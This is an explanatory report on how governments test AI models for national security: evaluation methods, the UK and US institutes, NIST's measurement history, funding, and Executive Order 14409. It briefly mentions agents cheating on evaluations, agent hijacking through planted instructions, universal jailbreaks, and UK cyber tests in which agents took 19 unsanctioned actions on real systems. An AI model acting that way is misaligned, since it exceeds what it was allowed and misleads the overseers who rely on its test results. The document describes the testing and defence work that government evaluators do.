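# Government testing of AI models for national security: benchmarks, held-out tests and state evaluation centres

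## What governments test, and which bodies do the testing

State bodies test advanced AI systems to measure what the systems can do and what harm people could do with them. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two institutes for this testing in November 2023, and around a dozen governments now have one or have promised one. Most of the systems they test are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and code. These models answer questions or, when connected to other software, carry out tasks as "agents". The tests focus mostly on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Officials can use the results to decide which models to trust, buy or restrict, and what to tell a company that is about to release one.

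### How a capability evaluation runs

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write working malware but refuse nearly everyone who asks for it.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a badly configured web server. The task is a copy of such a server on an isolated machine, with a secret string in a file that only an intruder could read. The evaluator gives the model a prompt that sets out the goal and the rules, along with tools, in this case a command line where it can run programs and read the output. In each attempt, the model issues commands one at a time, reading each result before issuing the next, until it submits a string or uses up its allowance of steps. An automatic scorer gives 1 if the string matches and 0 if it does not. Because a model's output varies from run to run,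 the evaluator repeats the attempt, say ten times, and then does the same with forty other servers. The aggregate score is usually the share of all attempts that succeeded.

Each of these steps involves a choice that can change the result. If a model breaks into a server on 30% of its attempts, its average score is 30%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The second number matters to an attacker who can retry freely. The prompt and the tools also affect the score. Evaluators use the term elicitation for prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that a test shows its real ability. When elicitation is poor, a low score may reflect only the tester's lack of effort.

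Scoring can also be too generous. A program that checks only for the correct string gives full marks to an agent that found the answer on the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) listed research on how agents cheat on standard evaluations among its recent work. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

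### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. Anyone can check the results of a public benchmark, but its items can also end up in the data developers use to train their next model, a problem known as contamination. The owner of a held-out test keeps its items from developers so that nobody can train on them. NIST calls such tests "sequestered" or "blind", and has announced a sequestered testbed for outside researchers. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, whereas the server example above involves only a single break-in. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task by comparing a group that uses the model with a comparable group that doesn't. If 20% of unaided novices complete a procedure and 35% of those with the model do, the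 uplift is 15 percentage points.

Tests do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described DualChem, a held-out chemistry benchmark that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed with the US government's testing centre. Experts curated its 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same procedure could yield something useful or something harmful. Scale ran roughly 30 models on the set. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, and their refusals did not track the balance of risk and benefit as the researchers expected.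 Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company held the data out because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without gaining the underlying skill.

If the 600 questions were a random sample of all the dual-use chemistry questions that someone might ask, a score of 67% would have a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p over n questions. The 95% interval would run from roughly 63% to 71%, and a model that scored three points lower might well be just as good, unless a question-by-question comparison showed otherwise. But experts picked the questions rather than drawing them at random, so even that interval is probably too narrow. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST's statistical guidance separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized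 accuracy", an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar questions. The two need different calculations, and for the second NIST suggests generalised linear mixed models. These are regressions that can account for differences between questions as well as between AI models, and they can estimate the uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly.

No formula can determine whether a test measures the right thing. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and external validity is whether the result holds outside the test conditions. DualChem illustrates the problem of construct validity. Its designers wanted to know how much a model could help a novice, but its scores are the percentage of written questions a model answers correctly, and no novices take part.

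### The bodies and their names

The two founding institutes have changed their names and emphasis, and one has moved to a different department. The international group they belong to has also changed its name and emphasis.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK launches its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit; the US founds the US AI Safety Institute within NIST |
| November 2024 | The International Network of AI Safety Institutes begins work, six months after governments agreed on it in Seoul |
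| February 2025 | The UK body becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US body becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | The Network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| July 2026 | The UK government moves its institute to the centre of government |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

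Both governments dropped the word "safety" deliberately. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference and tied it to weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. Critics read it as a retreat from questions of bias and free speech. In Washington, MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The American centre was renamed a second time because President Donald Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, used internal documents to describe the order's effects on the space agency. The centre's duties changed much less than its name. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement gave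 CAISI the duties of coordinating evaluations across federal agencies and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats both almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Where they sit, and what they can compel

The US centre belongs to NIST, a civilian measurement laboratory inside the Commerce Department. It leads unclassified evaluations through voluntary agreements with developers, and cannot make a company hand over a model or stop a release. The government added a classified track in June 2026 without creating such powers. Executive Order 14409, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.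 The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a weakness in this voluntary approach, since major developers may decline to take part. The centre can test open-weight models without a developer's agreement because anyone can download and run their trained parameters.

The centre has little basis in law. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 and that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and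 conceded that nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

It is also unclear who directs the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. By November, two former officials had said that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The director who arrived in April left within days, the next left after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to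 the president could bring the centre influence and money. The centre would benefit from more money, since it receives $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

The UK institute grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and it spent its first years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, and a later announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specified the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The American institute also moved closer to its head of government within a few months of the British one, but by informal arrangement rather than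 formal transfer.

The UK institute is close to government but has no powers of its own. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if the institute judged that the model posed a serious risk of helping people to develop weapons of mass destruction. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, said that AI should be regulated at the point of use and pointed to the laws that govern particular sectors. This falls well short of a power to block a release. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised its argument that the UK institute has excellent technical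 staff but depends on company goodwill and has no route to regulatory action.

In late July the institute ran 122 cyber tests, during which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, some of them on real systems outside the test. It found no resulting harm. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Narayan afterwards defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised the clause as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a "power to stop"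 among ten gaps in British law.

The Network is a forum in which government institutes compare methods and run joint exercises, and it has no powers over anyone. The UK institute has coordinated it since December 2025. Its members vary in size, funding and legal powers. Japan's institute, which dates from February 2024, has a staff of about 23 inside a government technology agency. Singapore's belongs to a university and South Korea's to a state research laboratory. Canada has committed C$50 million over five years, and Australia, which announced its institute in November 2025, has committed A$29.9 million over four. The European Union's AI Office is the member with enforcement powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models itself and require changes, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

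### Four uses of the results

The most familiar security use of AI evaluation is to warn governments about dangerous capabilities. If a model can help someone make a nerve agent or break into a computer system, officials want to know before the public can use it. They therefore carry out pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model before release, sometimes with its safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The US centre says it concentrates on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A measurement laboratory lacks some of the expertise this requires, so the centre chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). As of March 2026, NIST listed the other members as the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. One of the taskforce's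 stated goals is to pass findings to the agencies that do national security work. Intelligence officials therefore help design even the civil, unclassified part of American testing and read its results.

Governments also test other countries' models. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce Department to examine leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. NIST calls the resulting programme "rapid-fire evaluation". CAISI has evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released that June. Besides ability, its remit covers possible backdoors, foreign influence, the state of international competition, and agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by planting instructions in material it will read, such as an email. To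 measure vulnerability to hijacking, CAISI built an imitation office software suite, filled it with thousands of machine-written files, and wrote a program that generates and refines attacks by evolutionary search. The score is the effort needed to find an attack that works. NIST reported that the Chinese models were much more vulnerable than the American ones. CAISI also has the job of promoting American AI abroad, which is a reason to want it to disclose its methods when it publishes such comparisons.

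Governments also use evaluations when they buy AI models. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of the federal government, CAISI supports the evaluation of models during procurement for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. The Action Plan also asked for guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations. Buyers have more ordinary concerns than weapons experts, such as whether a model can do the work and whether it will leak files, but a poor result could shut a supplier out of a very large market even if no law bans its product.

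The remaining use is to support supervision, the continuing oversight of companies by regulators. The UK institute does not regulate companies, but it can inform the bodies that do. A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, to help it apply its functions "upstream", before a product reaches the public. In Brussels, the same office evaluates models and enforces the rules. Separating these roles, as Britain does, protects the institute's relations with the companies that give it access to their models. However, a worrying result has to be passed on several times before anyone can act on it, and whoever finally receives it may lack the legal power to do so.

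### Three views of the work

Observers disagree about how governments should test AI models. Advocates of open civil measurement argue that a result deserves trust only when outside scientists can inspect how the testers got it. Advocates of testing inside the security services reply that the most important tests depend on secret knowledge, and that publishing them would help adversaries, as well as developers who want to train their models to pass them. Sceptics think much of the testing is evaluation theatre, meaning that it gives the appearance of scrutiny but could not have changed any decision.

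The dispute over government testing is partly about values, such as how far to trust a state that keeps its methods secret. Evidence could settle much of the rest, at least partly, including whether held-out tests reveal anything that public benchmarks miss and whether a government can fairly test models from a country it regards as a rival. It is also uncertain whether scores from a simulated network or a set of chemistry questions predict what happens outside the test, and whether they change officials' decisions. If two institutes get different results for the same model, it is unclear whose method other countries should accept.

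## The case for open, civil measurement

A company that builds an AI model knows far more about it than the people who buy it or regulate its use, and the company chooses which test results to release. Advocates of open civil measurement want a neutral public body to run the same tests on every developer's models, score them by the same rule and publish enough detail for outsiders to find the body's mistakes. In the United States, they usually mean NIST, which has tested other kinds of pattern-recognition system in roughly this way since the late 1960s.

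### The argument

Selective reporting can mislead people even when every published figure is true. Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer of one compares them on 20 independent benchmarks. It counts a lead as real if luck alone would produce it only 2.5% of the time. The chance that its model gets at least one such lead is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The developer can then advertise that benchmark and leave out the other 19. Outsiders often lack the details they would need to detect this. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on the US centre's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, that some results come without error bars, and that many comparisons between models ignore uncertainty.

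Buyers and ministers can rarely run the tests themselves, because they would need specialists, computing power and, for dangerous capabilities, a version of the model without its safeguards. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes official briefings on advanced AI as infrequent and "sanitized". Its main example is the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House formed a task force within days, but weeks later the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

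A public laboratory with its own staff and tests could give officials an assessment of a model that doesn't come from the company selling it. Chris Fall, then the US centre's director, said in May 2026 that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI". ABC News compared the work with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars with dummies inside, share the data with the public and set national standards.

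The laboratory will also make mistakes, such as using a wrong answer key or a prompt that handicaps one company's model. A developer whose model scores badly has a strong motive to look for such errors, and can find them if the laboratory has published its methods. NIST's *shared data and community evaluations*, a set of slides on its earlier programmes, uses the programmers' saying "Many eyes made bugs shallow" to make the same point.

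### Fingerprints

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) counts hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems, beginning with fingerprint matching. In the late 1960s the FBI had more fingerprints than its staff could easily search by hand, and it worked with NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, on automating the search.

In *Matching Fingerprints by Computer* (1968), Wegstein, Rafferty and Pencak enlarged each print ten times and marked by hand the points where a ridge ends or splits, about 75 in a typical print. They entered each point into the computer as two coordinates and a direction. The program took a pair of points from each print and compared the distance between the points, the difference in their directions, and the angle between the first point's direction and the line to the second. If all three agreed within set tolerances, the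 program added one to the score and looked for another neighbour of the same starting point. It declared a match when the score reached four. The researchers thought they could find tolerances that would accept every true match, but the same settings would occasionally match two different fingers, and they left human examiners to catch those errors.

Every matching system has some version of this trade-off, and NIST later learned to measure it precisely. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress told NIST to develop and certify a standard for checking the identity of visa applicants. *NIST Biometrics Evaluations and Developments* (Garris and Wilson, 2005) describes how the tests worked. The evaluator assembles a "gallery" of prints from people enrolled in the system and a set of "probe" prints to match against it. The software compares every probe with every gallery print and gives each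 comparison a similarity score. For any threshold t, the true accept rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score above t, and the false accept rate is the share of different-person comparisons that do. Raising t lowers both rates. Plotting the true accept rate against the false accept rate for every value of t produces a curve, and the better of two systems is the one with the higher curve.

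In NIST's tests of vendors' fingerprint software, comparing 6,000 probe prints with 6,000 gallery prints produced 36 million scores. Only about 6,000 compared a person with themselves, so a false accept rate of 0.1% would mean about 36,000 wrong matches. In one study, NIST measured uncertainty by splitting 60,000 people into ten groups, drawing a curve for each and plotting the spread. It also checked the answer key, because official files sometimes list one person under two numbers or two people under one. Trained examiners reviewed the supposed matches with the lowest scores and the supposed non-matches with the highest.

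For US-VISIT, the programme that checks foreign travellers at the border, the fingerprint software accepted 99.6% of genuine identity claims at a false accept rate of 0.1%. It was less accurate when searching for a stranger. With two index fingers and a gallery of 5.7 million people, it found the right person 96% of the time at a false accept rate of 0.09%, which means missing about 2,400 people in a test with 60,000 searches. NIST advised the government that two index fingers were enough to confirm a claimed identity, but that searching its large existing databases required all ten fingers because the archives held many poor images.

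NIST also named the companies it tested. In 2003 it compared 34 fingerprint-matching systems from 18 firms and found a large gap between the best and the average. Route Fifty's *Automated fingerprint matching can be highly accurate* (2004) listed the top three vendors as NEC, Sagem Morpho and Cogent, each with accuracy consistently above 98%. NIST released its methods and results but withheld nearly all the images it had collected from other agencies since 2001, because they were "sensitive but unclassified". Even in this tradition, openness has usually meant publishing the methods and the top performers while withholding some of the test data.

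### The common-task method

The fingerprint tests mostly compared finished products. In speech recognition, NIST also used testing to speed up research, through the common-task method. The organiser sets one task and gives every team the same recordings and transcripts to train on. It then sends out new recordings without transcripts, and each team runs its system on them and returns the output. The organiser scores all the output with one program and publishes the results. Teams cannot tune their systems to the test recordings beforehand or choose how they are scored.

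NIST coordinated speech tests of this kind from 1987 for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The score was the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words spoken. If a system transcribes "show flights to Boston on Friday" as "show flight to Boston Friday", it has made one substitution and one deletion in six words, a rate of 33%. To count the errors, the scoring program first aligns the output words with the spoken words. NIST's program assigned four points to a substitution and three to an insertion or deletion, and chose the alignment with the lowest total. A substitution therefore added fewer points than a deletion plus an insertion, so a misheard word counted as one error instead of two.

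As systems improved, the tests moved to harder material. A chart in *Babel Overview* (2011), from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, covers NIST's speech tests from 1988 to 2009. The tests began with sentences read aloud from a limited vocabulary and moved on to news broadcasts and telephone conversations, some in Arabic and Mandarin. The chart also shows the error rate of human transcribers, roughly 2% to 4%, for comparison.

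Text retrieval, the science behind search engines, offers better evidence of what the method changed. In the early 1990s the largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents, and researchers had no standard way to compare their systems. NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 with about 750,000 documents, a set of queries, and judgments of which documents were relevant to each query. Nobody could read the whole collection for every query, so NIST used the participating teams' submissions to decide which documents to judge.

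Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) report in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* that Buckley, Singhal and Mitra ran successive years' versions of their search system on the original 1992 collection, so that easier questions could not explain any gains. The system's results improved by 20% to 25% a year on average. NIST quotes the study's estimate that every dollar spent on TREC brought researchers at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. That estimate is weaker evidence than the gains on the 1992 collection, because NIST commissioned the study and the estimate relies partly on asking researchers what the programme was worth to them.

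NIST has tested face recognition systems for faults that vendors had little reason to advertise. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test measured how the performance of current algorithms differed between demographic groups. NIST has also compared rival technologies, reporting in 2004 that the best fingerprint systems were far more accurate than the best face recognition systems. A border agency choosing between the two would have been unlikely to get that information from either industry.

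These precedents are less helpful for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Fingerprint and speech recognition tests can be scored against known facts, such as whether two prints come from the same finger or which words a speaker said, but a weapons test has no comparable answer key. NIST itself doubted in 2021 that any single metric could measure all of AI, and Keller and colleagues list as an open question whether tests before a model's release predict risk after it. Supporters can reply that search also lacked agreed measures before TREC, and that a measurement laboratory is the right place to develop such measures.

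### Five voluntary agreements

The US centre gets access to unreleased models through agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms.

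The agreements allow government staff to test models before release and again afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. They also cover sharing information with the companies, which can then fix problems if they choose. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before release.

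This arrangement gives the government its own tester, but it falls well short of a common task like TREC, in which all the teams worked on the same test and could read one another's results. The centre has a separate agreement with each developer and has published little about American models. It published detailed reports on China's DeepSeek, then stopped publishing evaluations altogether in 2026. Advocates of open measurement can fairly blame the way the government runs the centre, but the United States has still only partly built the system they are defending.

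### Whether goodwill is enough

A developer can refuse to hand over a model, or hand it over too late for a proper test. A tester that needs access to the developer's next model also has a reason not to embarrass the developer over the current one.

Supporters reply that cooperation has lasted. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements survived a change of president and a new mandate for the centre, and three more companies have since signed. Developers also benefit because government testers can find vulnerabilities before attackers do. The UK institute's tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request. Writing as the institute's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) said that developers keep coming back because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible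 and "grounded in real-world risk".

Industry groups have backed the US centre too. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* quoted Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, who called the centre the "right institutional home" for this work. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. However, Cooper was praising a body that brings companies together "on a voluntary basis", and his association wants testing led at the federal level. Industry support might not last if the centre could compel access or if it published an embarrassing result.

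The fingerprint precedent is weaker for AI. Vendors of matching software wanted to sell to the border and police agencies that relied on NIST's tests, so skipping the tests could have lost them sales. The big AI developers have many other customers. Federal agencies could create a similar incentive by refusing to buy models that the centre had not tested. If the centre relies on goodwill alone, developers will probably be more willing to submit models than to let it publish bad results.

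### Staff and money

IFP put the centre's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It then estimated how much the centre would need to do all the relevant jobs the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given it. IFP assumed about $351,000 a year for each technical post, based on a top-grade civil service salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover other costs. Dividing each line of the estimate by that figure gives the approximate number of posts.

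| Task | Annual cost | Approximate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff, overhead, contracting and computing | up to $32 million | |
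| Total | up to $84 million | |

Developing evaluations and standards is the most expensive of the four tasks. It includes building tests for hidden backdoors, which is still an open research problem. Running tests is also labour-intensive because, besides elicitation, staff have to read hundreds of pages of output to see whether a model solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. The first budget line would pay for recruiting researchers and working with DARPA, and the fourth for a larger American presence on international standards bodies.

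Computing is budgeted at only 8% of the amount for salaries and overhead, or about $6 million of the $84 million. That may be too little. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised a British briefing that said tests with small computing budgets can underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

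IFP also estimated that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million, enough for basic evaluations and standards but not for much work with industry or other countries. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, in a budget it prepared before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out. The House bill would provide $20 million a year, less than even the limited version needs, and would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, proposed removing the cap and then withdrew that amendment too.

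The UK institute (UK AISI) already works on something like the larger scale. Its budget is around $80 million a year, if the American appropriation of $10 million is about an eighth of it. It lists more than 100 technical staff. At IFP's rates, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's staff include former OpenAI and Google employees. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, published a report on two years of results and released Inspect, free testing software that other governments and companies use. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending.

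Britain is therefore the best evidence that a government can hire good testers and publish much of what they find. It is less clearly evidence for *civil* measurement, because Beaumont was previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

A larger budget alone would not have stopped the turnover of directors at the American centre in 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job after four days, and Fall resigned after three months.

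Supporters reply that the money, at least, is easy to find. IFP compares $84 million to the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and notes that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion research account. Other agencies could lend staff or pay the centre for evaluations. Congress could also create a foundation that lets companies and charities support the centre's work, though money from the companies it tests would make the centre's neutrality harder to defend.

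IFP also expects costs to shift over time, because a finished test "can run for many years" before it needs major changes, which frees the people who built it for other work. TREC's history gives some reason to doubt this. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said the programme had "revitalized" research on search, but he also told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search faded from the early 2000s, when its document collections failed to keep up with those of the search companies. AI models are improving much faster than search engines did, so a centre that builds its tests once and then cuts back could fall behind within months.

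## The case for classified testing, and the dispute over publication

Some of the tests that matter most to national security are hard to run in the open. To test whether a model could attack a power grid, an evaluator needs to know how hostile states attack power grids, and much of that knowledge is secret. Advocates of classified testing therefore want the security services to lead, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. President Trump ordered this for tests of cyber capability in June 2026. His administration also withheld material that his order had not classified, and most of the dispute since then has been about that material.

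### What secrecy protects

University teams usually build hacking tests from flaws that are already public. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, for example, asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. An intelligence agency may know about unpublished flaws, or about the methods a foreign hacking group is using now. It can use that knowledge to build more realistic tests, but publishing them would teach other attackers the same methods and could reveal how the agency learned of them.

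Published results can help attackers even if the test items stay secret. Suppose five models succeed in 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 40% of attempts at a certain kind of break-in. An attacker who picks a model at random succeeds 14% of the time on average, while one who has read the results can pick the best model and succeed 40% of the time. In a real case, CAISI (2026) and the UK institute reported on 23 July that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within four days.

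This argument has limits, because an attacker who tried each of the five models 20 times would almost certainly find the best one without any help. Keeping scores secret mostly hinders attackers who have little time or money. It also helps when a model is unreleased, since outsiders can't yet try it.

Secrecy also keeps test items out of training data, and it can make thresholds harder to game. If a company knows that a score of 60% will bring government attention, it can adjust its model until the model scores 58%.

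Security agencies can also act on what they find. If a model discovers a flaw in widely used software during a test, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can warn the software's maker and help the operators of exposed systems before the model comes out. A measurement laboratory would have to pass the finding to someone else first.

### Mythos Preview and the road to an order

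In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed people in Silicon Valley and Washington. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70. IFP noted that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to a hastily arranged meeting.

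A private company had therefore decided who would get a powerful hacking tool first, and the government had no settled procedure for testing the tool or deciding who else should have it. The government's position on Anthropic was also confused. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Yet The Daily Signal relayed a report that the NSA, part of Hegseth's department, was using Mythos Preview.

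Officials considered stronger measures than those in the executive order Trump signed. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to make the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local governments use. An early draft of the order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The White House scrapped that version in May. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, then helped secure a 30-day window and voluntary terms (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

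### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text the White House posted gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The benchmarks cover only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the order does not classify tests of whether models can help with chemical or biological weapons.

The benchmarks are used to identify "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities exceed a certain threshold. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The director of NIST, a civilian laboratory, has a consulting role in designing the whole system but is not listed among those consulted on these decisions.

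The order is less clear about who controls the results. Agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, reads this as giving the director power over sharing. On a narrower reading, the director decides only which models count as covered. Under either reading, developers have no right to see the results for their own models, and the government has no duty to publish any results.

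The voluntary framework is meant to let developers do three things:

- ask whether a model they are still building counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- help the government choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The government would therefore see the model first, but its guaranteed time could run out long before the public gets it. The framework also has to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property and guard against theft by insiders.

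The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics doubt that this makes the system voluntary. A developer can refuse to give early access but, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that being labelled a covered model "isn't voluntary at all". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, takes the criticism further.

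They have a point, because the government can pressure companies in other ways. By July it had used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor may decide it is safer to volunteer. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

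The order does give officials a way to use what they learn. A separate section creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with help from the NSA and CISA, to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. Companies join it voluntarily.

### How the centre went quiet

The civilian centre was in trouble before the order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed Collin Burns's removal as director in April partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement, Chris Fall, was a more conventional choice. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had since worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk.

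Six days after the centre announced its May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the announcement disappeared. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the link first led to an error page and later redirected to the centre's site. The Commerce Department gave no explanation.

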